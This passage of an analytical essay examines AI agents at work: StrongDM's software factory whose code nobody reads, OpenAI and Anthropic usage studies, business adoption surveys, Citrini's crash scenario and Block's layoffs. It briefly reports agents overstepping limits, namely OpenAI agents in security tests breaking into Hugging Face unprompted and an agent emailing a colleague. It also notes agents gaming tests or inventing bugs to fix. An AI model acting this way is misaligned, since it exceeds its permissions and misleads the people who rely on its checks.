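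The article then asks who is responsible when an access system fails because of an error no human saw. It names the engineers who designed the factory, the company that made the model and the company that sold the product. It argues that the fault would be hard to trace because nobody reviewed the code, wrote the test or built the simulated service. This is a little overstated, because the article also says StrongDM's people curate the scenarios. A customer would also ordinarily turn first to the company that sold the product, however it was made.

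The objection about disclosure is harder to answer. StrongDM could truthfully tell a buyer that agents had written the software, that other agents had tested it on copies of the buyer's services, and that its satisfaction score was above a threshold. The buyer could not judge whether that was good enough, because no industry standard defines a sufficient score and no auditing method covers software made this way. The contract would probably still contain the "as is" clause that software companies have used for decades to limit their liability. The Stanford article describes a possible warranty based on scenario coverage or on how faithful the simulated services are. It reports no examples of such a warranty, which is partly because insurers have no category for the risk.

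Its greatest worry is that, after a failure, people who stopped reading code years earlier may be unable to work out what went wrong. Osmani makes the same point about ordinary maintenance, arguing that people who stop reading their software will stop understanding it. This problem could develop too slowly for an early demonstration to reveal. StrongDM's founders could all read code when they started, but people hired to run such a factory in 2030 may not be able to.

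### What became of the team

StrongDM was already being sold when McCarthy published his account. Delinea (2026) announced an agreement to buy the company on 15 January, and *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition* (Ordman, 2026) reported the completed purchase on 5 March, a week before Mollick's essay, which doesn't mention the sale. Delinea, which also sells software for controlling access, did not disclose the price. In its March announcement, it praised StrongDM's method of granting access only when someone needs it but did not mention the factory. The sale is therefore not evidence that the factory succeeded or failed.

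The team released some of its work. StrongDM's *Factory*, an overview of its website, lists Attractor, the coding agent; CXDB, which stores the agents' conversations and results; and StrongDM ID, which handles logins and identity. When Willison described Attractor, its public version consisted of three files of detailed specification, and no code, for users to give to their chosen coding agent. The CXDB release contained about 32,000 lines of code in three languages.

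StrongDM ID, which gives each AI agent an identity linked to a human sponsor, went furthest commercially. On 19 March, the security-key maker Yubico (2026) announced that its hardware keys would work with StrongDM ID and Delinea's platform. When agents reach a step with serious consequences, such as releasing new software to customers, a person has to approve it with a physical key. Yubico advertised this for "AI Software Factory workflows", with early access from the second quarter. At least one of the factory's products had thus become part of a commercial platform, partly as a way to bring people back into automated work. The key proves that a particular person approved the step, though it can't show that they understood what they were approving.

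Chauhan has since described a more cautious factory than the one in the February rules. In *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), posted in May on his site navan.dev, he still wants people to remove themselves from the loop and distrusts any agent that grades its own work. But he prefers to let agents finish routine jobs and have risky ones wait for a person. He advises starting with one narrow, tedious task, such as updating a software component, and calls the idea of building any feature from any request "a demo that lies to you".

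Chauhan's favourite example is a pipeline that a coworker named "The Exterminator". It first decides whether a bug report describes a real bug, then tries to reproduce the problem. If it can't, it records what it tried and stops. If it can, a coding agent changes the code and repeats the test until the bug disappears. The pipeline then delivers the change with proof that the test failed before and passes now, and notes any remaining doubts. Chauhan considers it essential that the pipeline can stop without making a change, because an agent that has to produce a fix will invent a bug to fix.

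Chauhan, one of the three people who built the factory, also lists ways a factory can fail. The test may check the wrong thing, or the agent may learn to satisfy the test instead of the user. A simulated service can drift from the real one. People may also stop properly reading the changes that pile up for their approval, in which case the bottleneck has only moved. Outsiders raised much the same objections in February.

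### Later evidence on unreviewed code

In 2025, before StrongDM announced its factory, the security company Veracode found that 45% of the AI code samples in its benchmark failed security tests, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic adds Code Review to Claude Code for enterprises*. This figure, the most quoted on the security of AI code, is a strong reason to check a model's first attempt before releasing it. It is weaker evidence against StrongDM's method, which tests code over many rounds, and the models have improved since then.

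In *Building Attractor*, a Hacker News discussion, a commenter who had read some of the project's Rust code, very probably CXDB, found that it often ignored errors. When an operation failed, the program carried on with a default value, such as an empty list, and reported nothing. This can be harmless, but if a list of banned users fails to load and the program treats it as empty, the banned users get in. This is one reader's opinion of one program, but it illustrates a kind of fault that outside testing is bad at finding. Scenarios would miss it unless one of them made the list fail to load, whereas an experienced programmer reading the code could spot it in a minute.

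Companies that kept human review have had trouble keeping up with it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's code output per engineer tripled in a year and that reviewers were only skimming many proposed changes. Anthropic responded with a team of agents that reviews nearly every change. According to company figures reported by InfoQ (2026), the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and an average review took about 20 minutes. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, reports that Anthropic launched another set of reviewing agents in November.

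Anthropic sells these tools, and a comment isn't necessarily a real bug. If most of the comments are sound, though, human reviewers had been passing many changes that deserved one, so human review was a weaker guarantee than it seemed. The comments would also suggest that a factory where nobody and nothing reads the code would miss some problems, since close reading found them in changes that their authors thought were ready. StrongDM's rule forbids only human review, so the company could add agents that read the code.

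Few companies seem to have gone as far as StrongDM. PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* places six companies on a chart by how much of their code agents write and how closely people read it. StrongDM is in the controversial corner, where agents write everything, while Uber, Ramp and Cursor are near the middle. At PostHog, which makes tools for analysing how people use software, agents write about 70% of proposed changes and people skim or read at least 80% of those, so at most 14% of its changes are both written by agents and unread.

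Two figures from Jina Yoon, who wrote the article, help explain why. At PostHog, 63% of changed lines are in existing files, and fixes are the most common type of change, at 40%. StrongDM's team began with new programs and wrote about them within seven months, so its account offers little evidence about repairing old programs over years. Repairs also require information that a specification doesn't contain, because an engineer looking into a failure usually studies records of what the software did. Dev Interrupted's *Why software factories fail without humans*, a podcast with executives from three software toolmakers, likewise calls handling live failures the "final frontier" for AI. All three companies sell to human programmers, so they have a reason to take that view.

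A fair comparison would give similar jobs to a dark factory and to a team that reads its code, then compare their faults, security holes and repair costs over a year or more. None of this evidence comes close to that. It supports only the conclusion that agents can build substantial software whose code nobody reads, provided skilled people put great effort into the tests. StrongDM's case doesn't show that firms without such a factory fall behind.

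### The Twilight Factory

By August 2026, Mollick no longer considered the dark factory's minimal human involvement the right goal for most organisations. He still thought StrongDM's approach could make sense for software, where it is relatively easy to check whether something works. In a post on One Useful Thing that month, he used a July incident to ask when agents should involve people. OpenAI agents undergoing security tests had broken into Hugging Face, a public site for AI models and data, without anyone telling them to.

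He and his wife and research partner, Lilach Mollick, propose a "Twilight Factory" instead. Agents do most of the work, and a separate facilitator agent decides when to call on a person. The first reason to call on someone is to get approval, for example before spending money, contacting outsiders or opening sensitive files. Ethan Mollick had learned the need for approval on a small scale when one of two agents helping him with a task emailed a colleague. He blamed himself, because he had once given it permission to send messages.

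Agents should also ask people who have more expertise, since AI still lags far behind experts on parts of many jobs. Asking people also makes the ideas more varied. In a study with Christian Terwiesch, Lennart Meincke and others, Mollick found that AI produced more commercially viable ideas than groups of people did, but that its ideas were very similar to one another. Better prompts brought the variety close to human levels, but people still came up with kinds of ideas that the AI did not. A company that took all its strategies from one model would risk choosing from a narrow range of ideas.

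The last reason is that a decision is interesting. Mollick borrows the game designer Sid Meier's description of games as a series of interesting decisions. He writes that "we will have automated the wrong half of the job" if agents take all the interesting decisions and leave people with approvals and failures.

The proposal's practical weakness is that a facilitator agent has to recognise when it needs help, and AI is still poor at judging when to say "I don't know". Approval is the easiest part to secure because a company can block certain actions until a person agrees, as Yubico's keys do, without relying on the agent's judgement. But blocking actions can't make an agent recognise when a colleague would have a better idea.

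A reader who replied to the post doubted that employers would want such a factory. The reader argued that managers have no motive to preserve enjoyable work if doing so makes automation less efficient. They may even exploit the enjoyment, as in journalism and teaching, where people accept low pay for work they see as a calling. This objection is weak against approval and expertise, which protect the employer from expensive mistakes, and against variety, which can also make money. It is much stronger against reserving interesting decisions for people. Mollick's practical argument is that those decisions train future experts, but the training slows a firm's work today, and a competitor can hire the experts once they are ready.

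## Agents at OpenAI and in ordinary companies

StrongDM's software factory involved three people, while OpenAI has moved nearly its whole workforce to agents. Mollick calls OpenAI "a sort of canary in the coal mine" for work elsewhere, but in his March essay he wrote that "remarkably little has changed in most organizations". Both statements can be true if OpenAI is ahead of other companies. But OpenAI may be so unusual that other companies won't follow it, or will take decades to do so.

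### OpenAI's records of its own staff

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares how three groups used Codex and ChatGPT up to 11 June 2026: people with personal accounts, people with business accounts, and OpenAI's own workers. Automated classifiers sorted the requests, so no researcher read the messages. Usage records like these show what people did without relying on their memory, as a survey would.

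| Measure, June 2026 | Personal accounts | Business accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | nearly all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill (a reusable workflow) that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

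The token shares make agents look more widespread than they are. Suppose one engineer in a team of four runs agents that generate 97,000 tokens, while the other three generate 1,000 each in ChatGPT. Agents then account for 97% of the team's tokens but an average of only 25% of each engineer's tokens. Among engineers with business accounts, Johnston and colleagues found that Codex produced 88.3% of the combined tokens but an average of 26.8% of each engineer's tokens. Codex generates most of the tokens on business accounts, but only about one business user in six had used it.

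At OpenAI, agents spread from engineers to everyone else within months. By January 2026, Codex already accounted for more than half of engineers' AI use, while lawyers and recruiters hardly used it. Its share in those departments reached about 20% in early April and about 75% within a month. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the average lawyer or recruiter now generates more than 85% of their tokens with Codex. Some of this is work they couldn't easily have done before, since over a quarter of what business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding.

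Mollick writes that legal, HR and other non-technical staff adopted agents "at nearly the same rate" as coders. That is roughly right about the level of adoption they reached by June, but they started later and adopted agents faster. They also had a lot of help, since OpenAI ran training sessions during those months and put no limit on how much AI its staff could use.

The average legal worker with a business account outside OpenAI generated only 1.9% of their tokens with Codex. Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what the models can do, use would be similar wherever the same model is available. They attribute the gap to factors such as access to files, management expectations, workers' skills and ways of reviewing the results. This is the study's most useful finding for other firms, because it suggests that buying the tool is easier than creating the conditions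 for workers to use it.

Mollick also reports that a quarter of OpenAI's workers have at least four agents running at once every week. Johnston and colleagues found that 28.6% of OpenAI's users ran five or more agents at once at some point in the week before 11 June. Mollick's four is therefore slightly low, but his "every week" goes further than one week of data can support. The measure is also generous, since it takes each person's peak and counts any overlap of more than 30 seconds. On 11 June, the median employee's agents ran for a combined two and a half hours. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours, the equivalent of three agents running around the clock.

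Some of the largest numbers in the study are hard to interpret. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median OpenAI researcher's token output rose 56-fold and the median legal worker's rose 13-fold. But an agent that needs five attempts to fix a bug generates more tokens than one that succeeds immediately. The share of personal Codex users who made at least one request for work that would take a person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December to 25.6% in May. A language model estimated those hours from the requests, and the figure doesn't show whether Codex finished the work.

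Mollick describes the research as a joint study by OpenAI and academic economists. The two academics without a position at OpenAI, David Holtz of Columbia and Prasanna Tambe of Wharton, where Mollick also teaches, worked on it as paid OpenAI contractors. The Next Web points out that every statistic comes from a firm with a financial interest in promoting Codex. The basic counts are probably accurate, because OpenAI needs them to run its business. But OpenAI chose what to count, and the study doesn't measure whether the work was good, saved time or made money.

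### Who succeeds with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of its customers, does try to measure success. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read the transcripts and rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale. The rating is specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong.

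Claude also judged whether each session achieved its goal. A session counted as a "verified" success only if the transcript also contained evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher in 28% to 33%. Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, though Anthropic suspects that managers may just be more likely to tell Claude when they got what they wanted.

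Experts also got more from each instruction. A typical expert prompt led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for other users.

These results support Mollick's summary that expertise mattered more than profession. But most of the gain came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject was nearly as useful as mastery.

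The method may exaggerate the effect of expertise, because Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. Someone whose session went badly for other reasons could therefore look like a novice. Anthropic compared sessions of similar type, value and date, but that doesn't solve this problem. The sample is also self-selected. A lawyer who opens a coding agent is probably more comfortable with technology than most lawyers, so a law firm can't use the results to predict what would happen if it gave Claude Code to everyone.

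The sessions look less like handing over a whole job than Mollick's account suggests. A typical one had about four prompts, each followed by around ten actions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of those about how to do it. This is closer to managing than co-intelligence was, but the person still directs the work during the session. The study leaves out automated runs with no person present, so it understates how much work people hand over completely.

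Programming still makes up the largest share of that work. In a separate analysis by Anthropic, reported by The Decoder, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through the company's programming interface. No other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

### A quarter of businesses, or more than half

General surveys show much lower AI use. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that the Census Bureau found 25.0% of US businesses use AI, with rates above 60% among computing and publishing firms. According to Gallup, 16% of US employees used AI at work daily in August, and 53% used it at least a few times a year. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published the same month, 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

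Other surveys find far more use. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September. That figure very probably comes from Ramp, which handles companies' card payments and bills, and so describes Ramp's customers rather than all firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI.

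Part of the disagreement comes from how surveys count firms. The Census Bureau's headline figure gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. If nine firms with ten workers each don't use AI and one firm with 910 workers does, 10% of firms use it but 91% of people work for a firm that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which analyses a special Census Bureau survey from last winter, reports that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. A survey with many large firms in its sample will therefore report more use than the Census Bureau does, even if everybody answers accurately.

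The wording of the survey question also makes a large difference. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this question was not meant to cover simple tasks such as drafting emails. The Bureau then began asking about "any business function". Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) notes that measured use jumped from about 10% to about 18% after the change, although firms had probably changed their habits very little.

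The Census Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026 to comply with an executive order. It now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new name seems to have confused few people. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts AI use in healthcare at 24.6% just before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two figures.

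None of these questions separates agents from chatbots. eMarketer's *Frequency of AI Use Among US Employees, Q2 2023-Q3 2025* (2025) reproduces the question in which Gallup asks employees how often they "use artificial intelligence" in their role. Someone who has a chatbot reword an email every morning would give the same answer as someone who runs five agents all day. The Census Bureau formerly listed "virtual agents" among its examples of AI, but most businesses would take that to mean the chat window on a customer service page. The surveys can show whether a firm uses AI, but not whether it has made the change Mollick describes.

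They are still enough to test his statement about most organisations, because a firm that doesn't use AI can't have reorganised its work around agents. In the two weeks to 8 March, just before the essay came out, 18.9% of US businesses had used AI in any function, so more than four in five weren't using even chatbots. Many of the businesses that did use AI used it narrowly. In last winter's Census Bureau survey, 57% of them had it in three or fewer business functions.

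Evidence that AI has affected employment or productivity is weaker still. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said it had affected neither at their firm over the past three years. More than two-thirds of them used AI regularly, but for only an hour and a half a week on average. Nine days before Mollick's essay, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* that Goldman Sachs saw no link between AI and productivity across the economy, though it found gains of about 30% in two specific uses. Tabarrok notes that 95.7% of firms in the Census Bureau's survey said AI had not changed how many people they employed.

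Employees are more positive. Gallup found in May that 65% of those in organisations that had introduced AI thought it had improved their productivity. However, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most see no change in collaboration or mental effort. AI seems to have sped up parts of their jobs without otherwise changing them.

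Speeding up one part of a project may add little to a firm's results. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time on a project and agents do it ten times as fast. If the rest of the work doesn't speed up, the project still takes 73% of the original time. Johnston and colleagues cite research that found this kind of bottleneck in software, where large gains on individual tasks only partly carried over to finished products. This could explain why 65% of employees report a benefit while McKinsey's figure for profits stays flat.

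Mollick's statement was therefore right in March, and most of it still holds in December. Use has grown, and much may have changed in some large firms, but the typical business still reports not using AI.

### Slow diffusion or an early warning

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known argument that this gap will close slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Better methods can arrive quickly, but people and organisations have to learn new habits, redesign jobs and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's economic effects to take decades. Their examples of normal technology include electricity, so they don't mean that these effects will be small.

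Johnston and colleagues also use electricity as their example. Factories once ran all their machines from one central steam engine. Many owners at first replaced it with one large electric motor and left everything else alone, which gained them little. The larger gains came when they gave machines their own small motors and could then arrange the factory floor around the work. That took decades, partly because rebuilding a factory is expensive. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else resembles the factory with one large motor.

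Mollick doubts that this history will repeat itself. In June he wrote that the instability around AI arises because institutions moving at human speed are trying to keep up with a much faster technology, and that the gap will widen. He and the Princeton authors agree that organisations change slowly, but they disagree about whether that slowness will protect firms from sudden shocks and whether a firm like OpenAI shows what other firms will become or is an exception.

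There are good reasons to think agents will spread faster than electric motors did. Johnston and colleagues note that a team can try a new way of working with agents without replacing a building. The OpenAI departments that adopted agents later also switched faster than its engineers had, which suggests that a transition gets easier once somebody nearby has worked out how to do it. And according to Lichtenberg, the share of firms using AI is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier.

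The Census Bureau's figure for the share of US businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% a year later. Half of US businesses will use AI towards the end of 2029 if the share keeps rising at that rate, or early in 2029 if adoption follows the S-shaped curve common for new technologies. This is quick compared with electrification but slow compared with OpenAI, where Codex's share of the average worker's tokens went from under 10% to over 85% in less than a year. Both forecasts cover any use of AI, including the occasional question to a chatbot.

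Ordinary firms aren't yet catching up with the leaders. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares the top tenth of its business customers, by AI use, with typical ones. The leaders generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user in January and 8.3 times as many in the latest figures. We would expect this if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, since a few firms reorganise and the rest don't. We would also expect it if Mollick is right, because the first firms pull ahead in the early stages of any rapid spread, so the widening gap can't settle the question by itself.

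Johnston and colleagues say that outside organisations were using AI in June 2026 much as OpenAI had in the second half of 2025, which puts them six to eleven months behind. OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters began using Codex for most of their AI work around April 2026. If other firms are following the same path, their lawyers and recruiters should reach that point between October 2026 and March 2027. OpenAI will have been a poor guide to the timing if the average outside lawyer is still generating only a few per cent of their tokens with agents by then.

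Early signs are ambiguous about whether business customers are adopting agents the way OpenAI has. *Enterprise signals* reports that the number of legal staff using Codex each week at these companies has grown 108-fold since February, but the share using it could still be small. If one in 10,000 legal staff used it in February, about 1% would be using it now.

Firms could use agents heavily without changing how they work or earning more, so even a rapid rise in use would not prove Mollick right. Researchers would need to follow comparable firms that adopted agents at different times and see whether the early adopters increased their output or profit. Surveys could help by asking how many hours of work people hand over to agents without supervising each step, instead of whether they use AI.

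An experiment would be better still. Johnston and colleagues describe one in which some workers received an earlier kind of AI tool for email, meetings and writing. They saved time, especially on email, but there was little sign that they took on more or different work. A company could repeat this with agents, giving every department the software but only some the training, file access and review procedures that OpenAI's staff had. If only the departments with the extra help changed how they worked, adoption would depend mainly on what managers do, and a determined firm could probably follow OpenAI within a year or two. If neither group changed much, OpenAI's experience would be a poor guide to ordinary companies.

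## Citrini's scenario and the layoffs at Block

Few ordinary firms had reorganised around agents by February 2026, but investors were already guessing which firms agents would ruin. Mollick's forecast of rolling disruption relies heavily on one week that month. On 22 February, Citrini, a little-known research firm, published a scenario describing an economic collapse. Four days later Block, which owns Square and Cash App, announced that it would lay off two-fifths of its staff.

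### A memo from June 2028

Citrini Research, which James van Geelen founded in 2023, became known for spotting investments in AI and weight-loss drugs early. Its *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", is written as a memo from June 2028. In the scenario, unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. Citrini and its co-author Alap Shah, who supplied the idea, call it "a scenario, not a prediction".

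The trouble in the memo starts with business software. A competent programmer with Claude Code or Codex can copy the main functions of a mid-sized product in weeks, so customers threaten to build their own, and one bargains for a 30% discount. Software companies that charge per user also lose revenue when their customers lay people off. A client of ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work, cancels 15% of its licences when it cuts 15% of its staff. ServiceNow then cuts 15% of its own staff and spends the savings on AI.

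Falling sales don't stop this process, because companies pay for AI with the money they save on wages. In the memo's example, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its combined spending has fallen by 14%. A company with falling sales therefore has good reason to replace more employees with AI, and the people it lays off spend less, which reduces sales at other companies.

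In the scenario, agents also shop for people. They compare every delivery app before ordering a meal, so DoorDash loses the customers who used it out of habit. They pay in digital currencies to avoid the 2% to 3% fee on card purchases, which hurts Mastercard and the banks that issue cards. American Express loses fees too, and it is also hurt because many of its cardholders are white-collar workers who have lost their jobs.

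Debt then turns a recession into a financial crisis. In the memo, the top tenth of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending, so a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3% to 4%. A product manager who earned $180,000 at Salesforce ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. People like her had been the safest borrowers in a $13 trillion mortgage market. Zendesk, which makes customer-service software, defaults on a $5 billion loan that made sense only if customers kept renewing their subscriptions. Investment firms had put the savings of life insurance customers into such loans, so the losses spread to insurers.

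A story with this many steps can be plausible at each one and still be unlikely. If five steps each had a two-in-three chance of following from the one before, all five would happen about 13% of the time. A summary of Odd Lots' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), a podcast interview from six days later, puts the scenario's probability at 10% to 15%. Van Geelen defends it there by saying that nobody has ever tested the financial system against such a transition. That is a sensible reason to write a scenario, though many readers took this one as a forecast.

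### What fell on 23 February

The S&P 500 fell 1% on the Monday and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 1.7%. Choe (2026) noted in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* that these losses were much smaller than those in the tariff panic of the previous April. Some companies' shares fell far more than the indexes. Most of the figures below come from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026), and the one for Mastercard comes from Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no “Liberation Day” from tariffs or AI risk*.

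| Company | Fall | Named in Citrini's memo | Other reported causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.1% | No | News that Claude can modernise programs written in COBOL |
| Datadog | 11.3% | No | General fear of AI competition in software |
| CrowdStrike | 9.9% | No | An Anthropic tool that finds security flaws in code |
| KKR | 8.9% | Yes | Worry about investments in software companies |
| Capital One | 8.8% | Yes | Fear that high earners would spend less |
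| Expedia | 7.4% | No, but travel sites in general | Weak travel and consumer shares |
| American Express | 7.2% | Yes | Fear that high earners would spend less |
| Mastercard | nearly 6% | Yes | None given |

The three largest falls in the table were at companies the memo doesn't mention. IBM's fall had a clear cause of its own, since part of its business is helping customers maintain old systems written in languages such as COBOL, which is decades old. President Trump had also raised a temporary tariff on imports from 10% to 15% that weekend, which hurt retailers such as Nike, and heavy snow had grounded thousands of flights. Expedia's shares could have fallen because of the snow, the tariff or the memo, and the share price alone can't show which.

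Citrini's influence is clearest in the share prices of payment companies. Neither Choe nor Briefing.com mentions the memo, but Briefing.com attributes the falls at American Express and Capital One to fears that AI would slow spending by high earners, which is Citrini's argument. Wealth Professional relayed a CNBC report that people on trading floors were citing the memo. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this was perhaps the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction", and "partly" is accurate. Mollick's phrase "major stock market price shifts" is fair for some companies but not for the market as a whole.

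The economist Noah Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, thinks traders got scared and sold the companies the memo named. He thinks analysts who cover Mastercard had probably considered AI before a blogger mentioned it. He also points to DoorDash, whose shares fell too. Its app was easy to copy long before AI, and its profits depend on having more restaurants, drivers and customers than its rivals, and a coding agent can't create those.

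Yet the falls weren't necessarily irrational. If the scenario would destroy 60% of American Express's value, an investor who raised its probability from zero to 12% should pay about 7% less for the shares. They fell by almost exactly that much, and 12% is within the range in the Odd Lots summary. Smith's objection still applies, because the memo contained no new facts to justify raising the probability.

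### Whether the spiral would happen

Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, published the best-known rebuttal two days after the memo. The firm accuses commentators of confusing how fast AI improves with how fast companies adopt it: "Recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption." Daily use of AI at work looked stable in survey data, and job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year.

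The job postings are good evidence that the collapse hadn't begun, but Citrini never claimed it had. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, writes that the memo describes software and consulting jobs as already collapsing. But the memo's invented headlines date the sharp fall in postings to November and December 2026, and it ends with a note to readers in February that the "negative feedback loops have not begun."

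Citadel also argues that mass automation would limit itself. If every company tried to replace its office workers at once, demand would push up the price of computing power until people were cheaper for some tasks. This limit is real but may be weak. In Mollick's figures, the price of a correct answer to science questions fell 750-fold, so the point at which people become cheaper may keep moving.

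Citadel's main objection comes from national accounting. Everything an economy produces shows up as consumption, investment, government spending or exports. Citrini describes "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the statistics but never reaches households. Citadel replies that output can't keep rising while total demand collapses. This is true, but most of the memo's story is consistent with it. In the boom, companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres, which counts as investment, and by mid-2027 output is falling along with consumption. The disagreement is over whether investment and government spending would make up for lost wages, which can't be settled by accounting alone.

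Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, makes the point about demand without relying on an identity. Streaming wiped out video rental shops within a few years, and their workers suffered, but there was no general crisis. When technology makes some things cheaper, their customers have more money left for everything else. Krugman allows one exception: the losers might have so much debt that they cut their spending by more than the winners raise theirs. He sees no evidence for that. Citrini tries to describe this exception with its mortgages and software loans, so whether a crash is possible depends on how much debt the people and firms most exposed to AI carry.

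Falling prices don't guarantee that workers share in the gains. Lichtenberg reports that some commentators found partial support for Citrini in the "Engels' pause", the decades around 1800 when British output per head grew and wages stagnated. The pause is a good precedent for Citrini's worry about who benefits, but not for a collapse, since the British economy kept growing throughout.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), published a week after the memo, models why companies might automate too much even if they could all see the danger. In the baseline model, a company saves s on each task it hands to AI. The dismissed worker spends less, which costs the whole industry ℓ in sales. With N identical companies, each one loses only ℓ/N from its own decision, and its rivals lose the rest.

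Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, so s is $70. Dismissed workers recover 30% of their lost income through new jobs or benefits, which leaves them $70 short for each automated task. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. With ten companies, the one that automates loses $3.50 of those sales and the other nine lose $31.50. The automating company therefore gains $66.50 from the first task, while the industry gains only $35. Each further task is harder to automate, so companies eventually stop, but only after automating 1.9 times as much as would be best for their combined profits.

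In the model, promises to limit automation don't work, because each company does better by automating, no matter what its rivals do. A tax of $31.50 per automated task would correct the incentive. A monopolist doesn't need the tax because it bears the whole loss itself.

This supports Citrini's claim that rational companies might not slow down on their own, but it doesn't show that the economy would collapse. With these numbers, some automation still benefits the industry, but companies automate more than that. The baseline assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products and that cheaper production never leads a company to produce more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the distortion remains when they relax assumptions like these, but its size depends on them.

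*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labour market in which companies can expand and AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. AI that cost 70% of a human wage raised unemployment by 4.1 percentage points, while AI that cost as much as a person raised it by 9.2 points. Cheaper AI did less harm because companies lowered their prices, sold more and needed more workers, both human and AI. In Citrini's spiral, by contrast, cheaper AI always means more layoffs. How strongly customers respond to lower prices therefore matters more than almost anything in the memo, and it varies by industry.

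By October, investors had largely changed their minds about software. Jose (2026), in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*, reported on 6 October that rising earnings forecasts were lifting the shares and that several analysts thought fears of disruption had been largely overstated. A week later Ehsan (2026), in *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April*, reported that one software fund had gained 41% since April. The new high in Jose's report means the sector was worth more than on the Friday before the memo came out.

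The memo had predicted a very different October for software, with ServiceNow's growth slowing and its shares falling 18%. Its forecast for the wider market was much closer. It had the S&P 500 approaching 8,000 at that point, and the index reached about 7,800 in the autumn. Citrini's crash comes in 2027, so the share prices can't rule it out, but they do count against the first step in the scenario.

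### Block cuts 4,000 jobs

Block announced on 26 February that it would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. Mollick gives the reduction as 40%, which is closer than the "nearly half" in several headlines.

Jack Dorsey, Block's chief executive, opened his letter to shareholders with the layoffs. "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company", he wrote (Kurtenbach, 2026). He added that a much smaller team using AI could do more and do it better. According to *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (Angelo, 2026), he also predicted that most companies would make similar cuts within a year. That looks very unlikely, since by November only a quarter of US businesses reported using AI.

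SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Block's gross profit rose 24% to $2.87 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Payment Expert's *AI made us do it* (2026) says the layoffs came after one of the strongest financial years in the company's history. Financial distress therefore can't explain them, although a profitable company may still employ more people than it needs.

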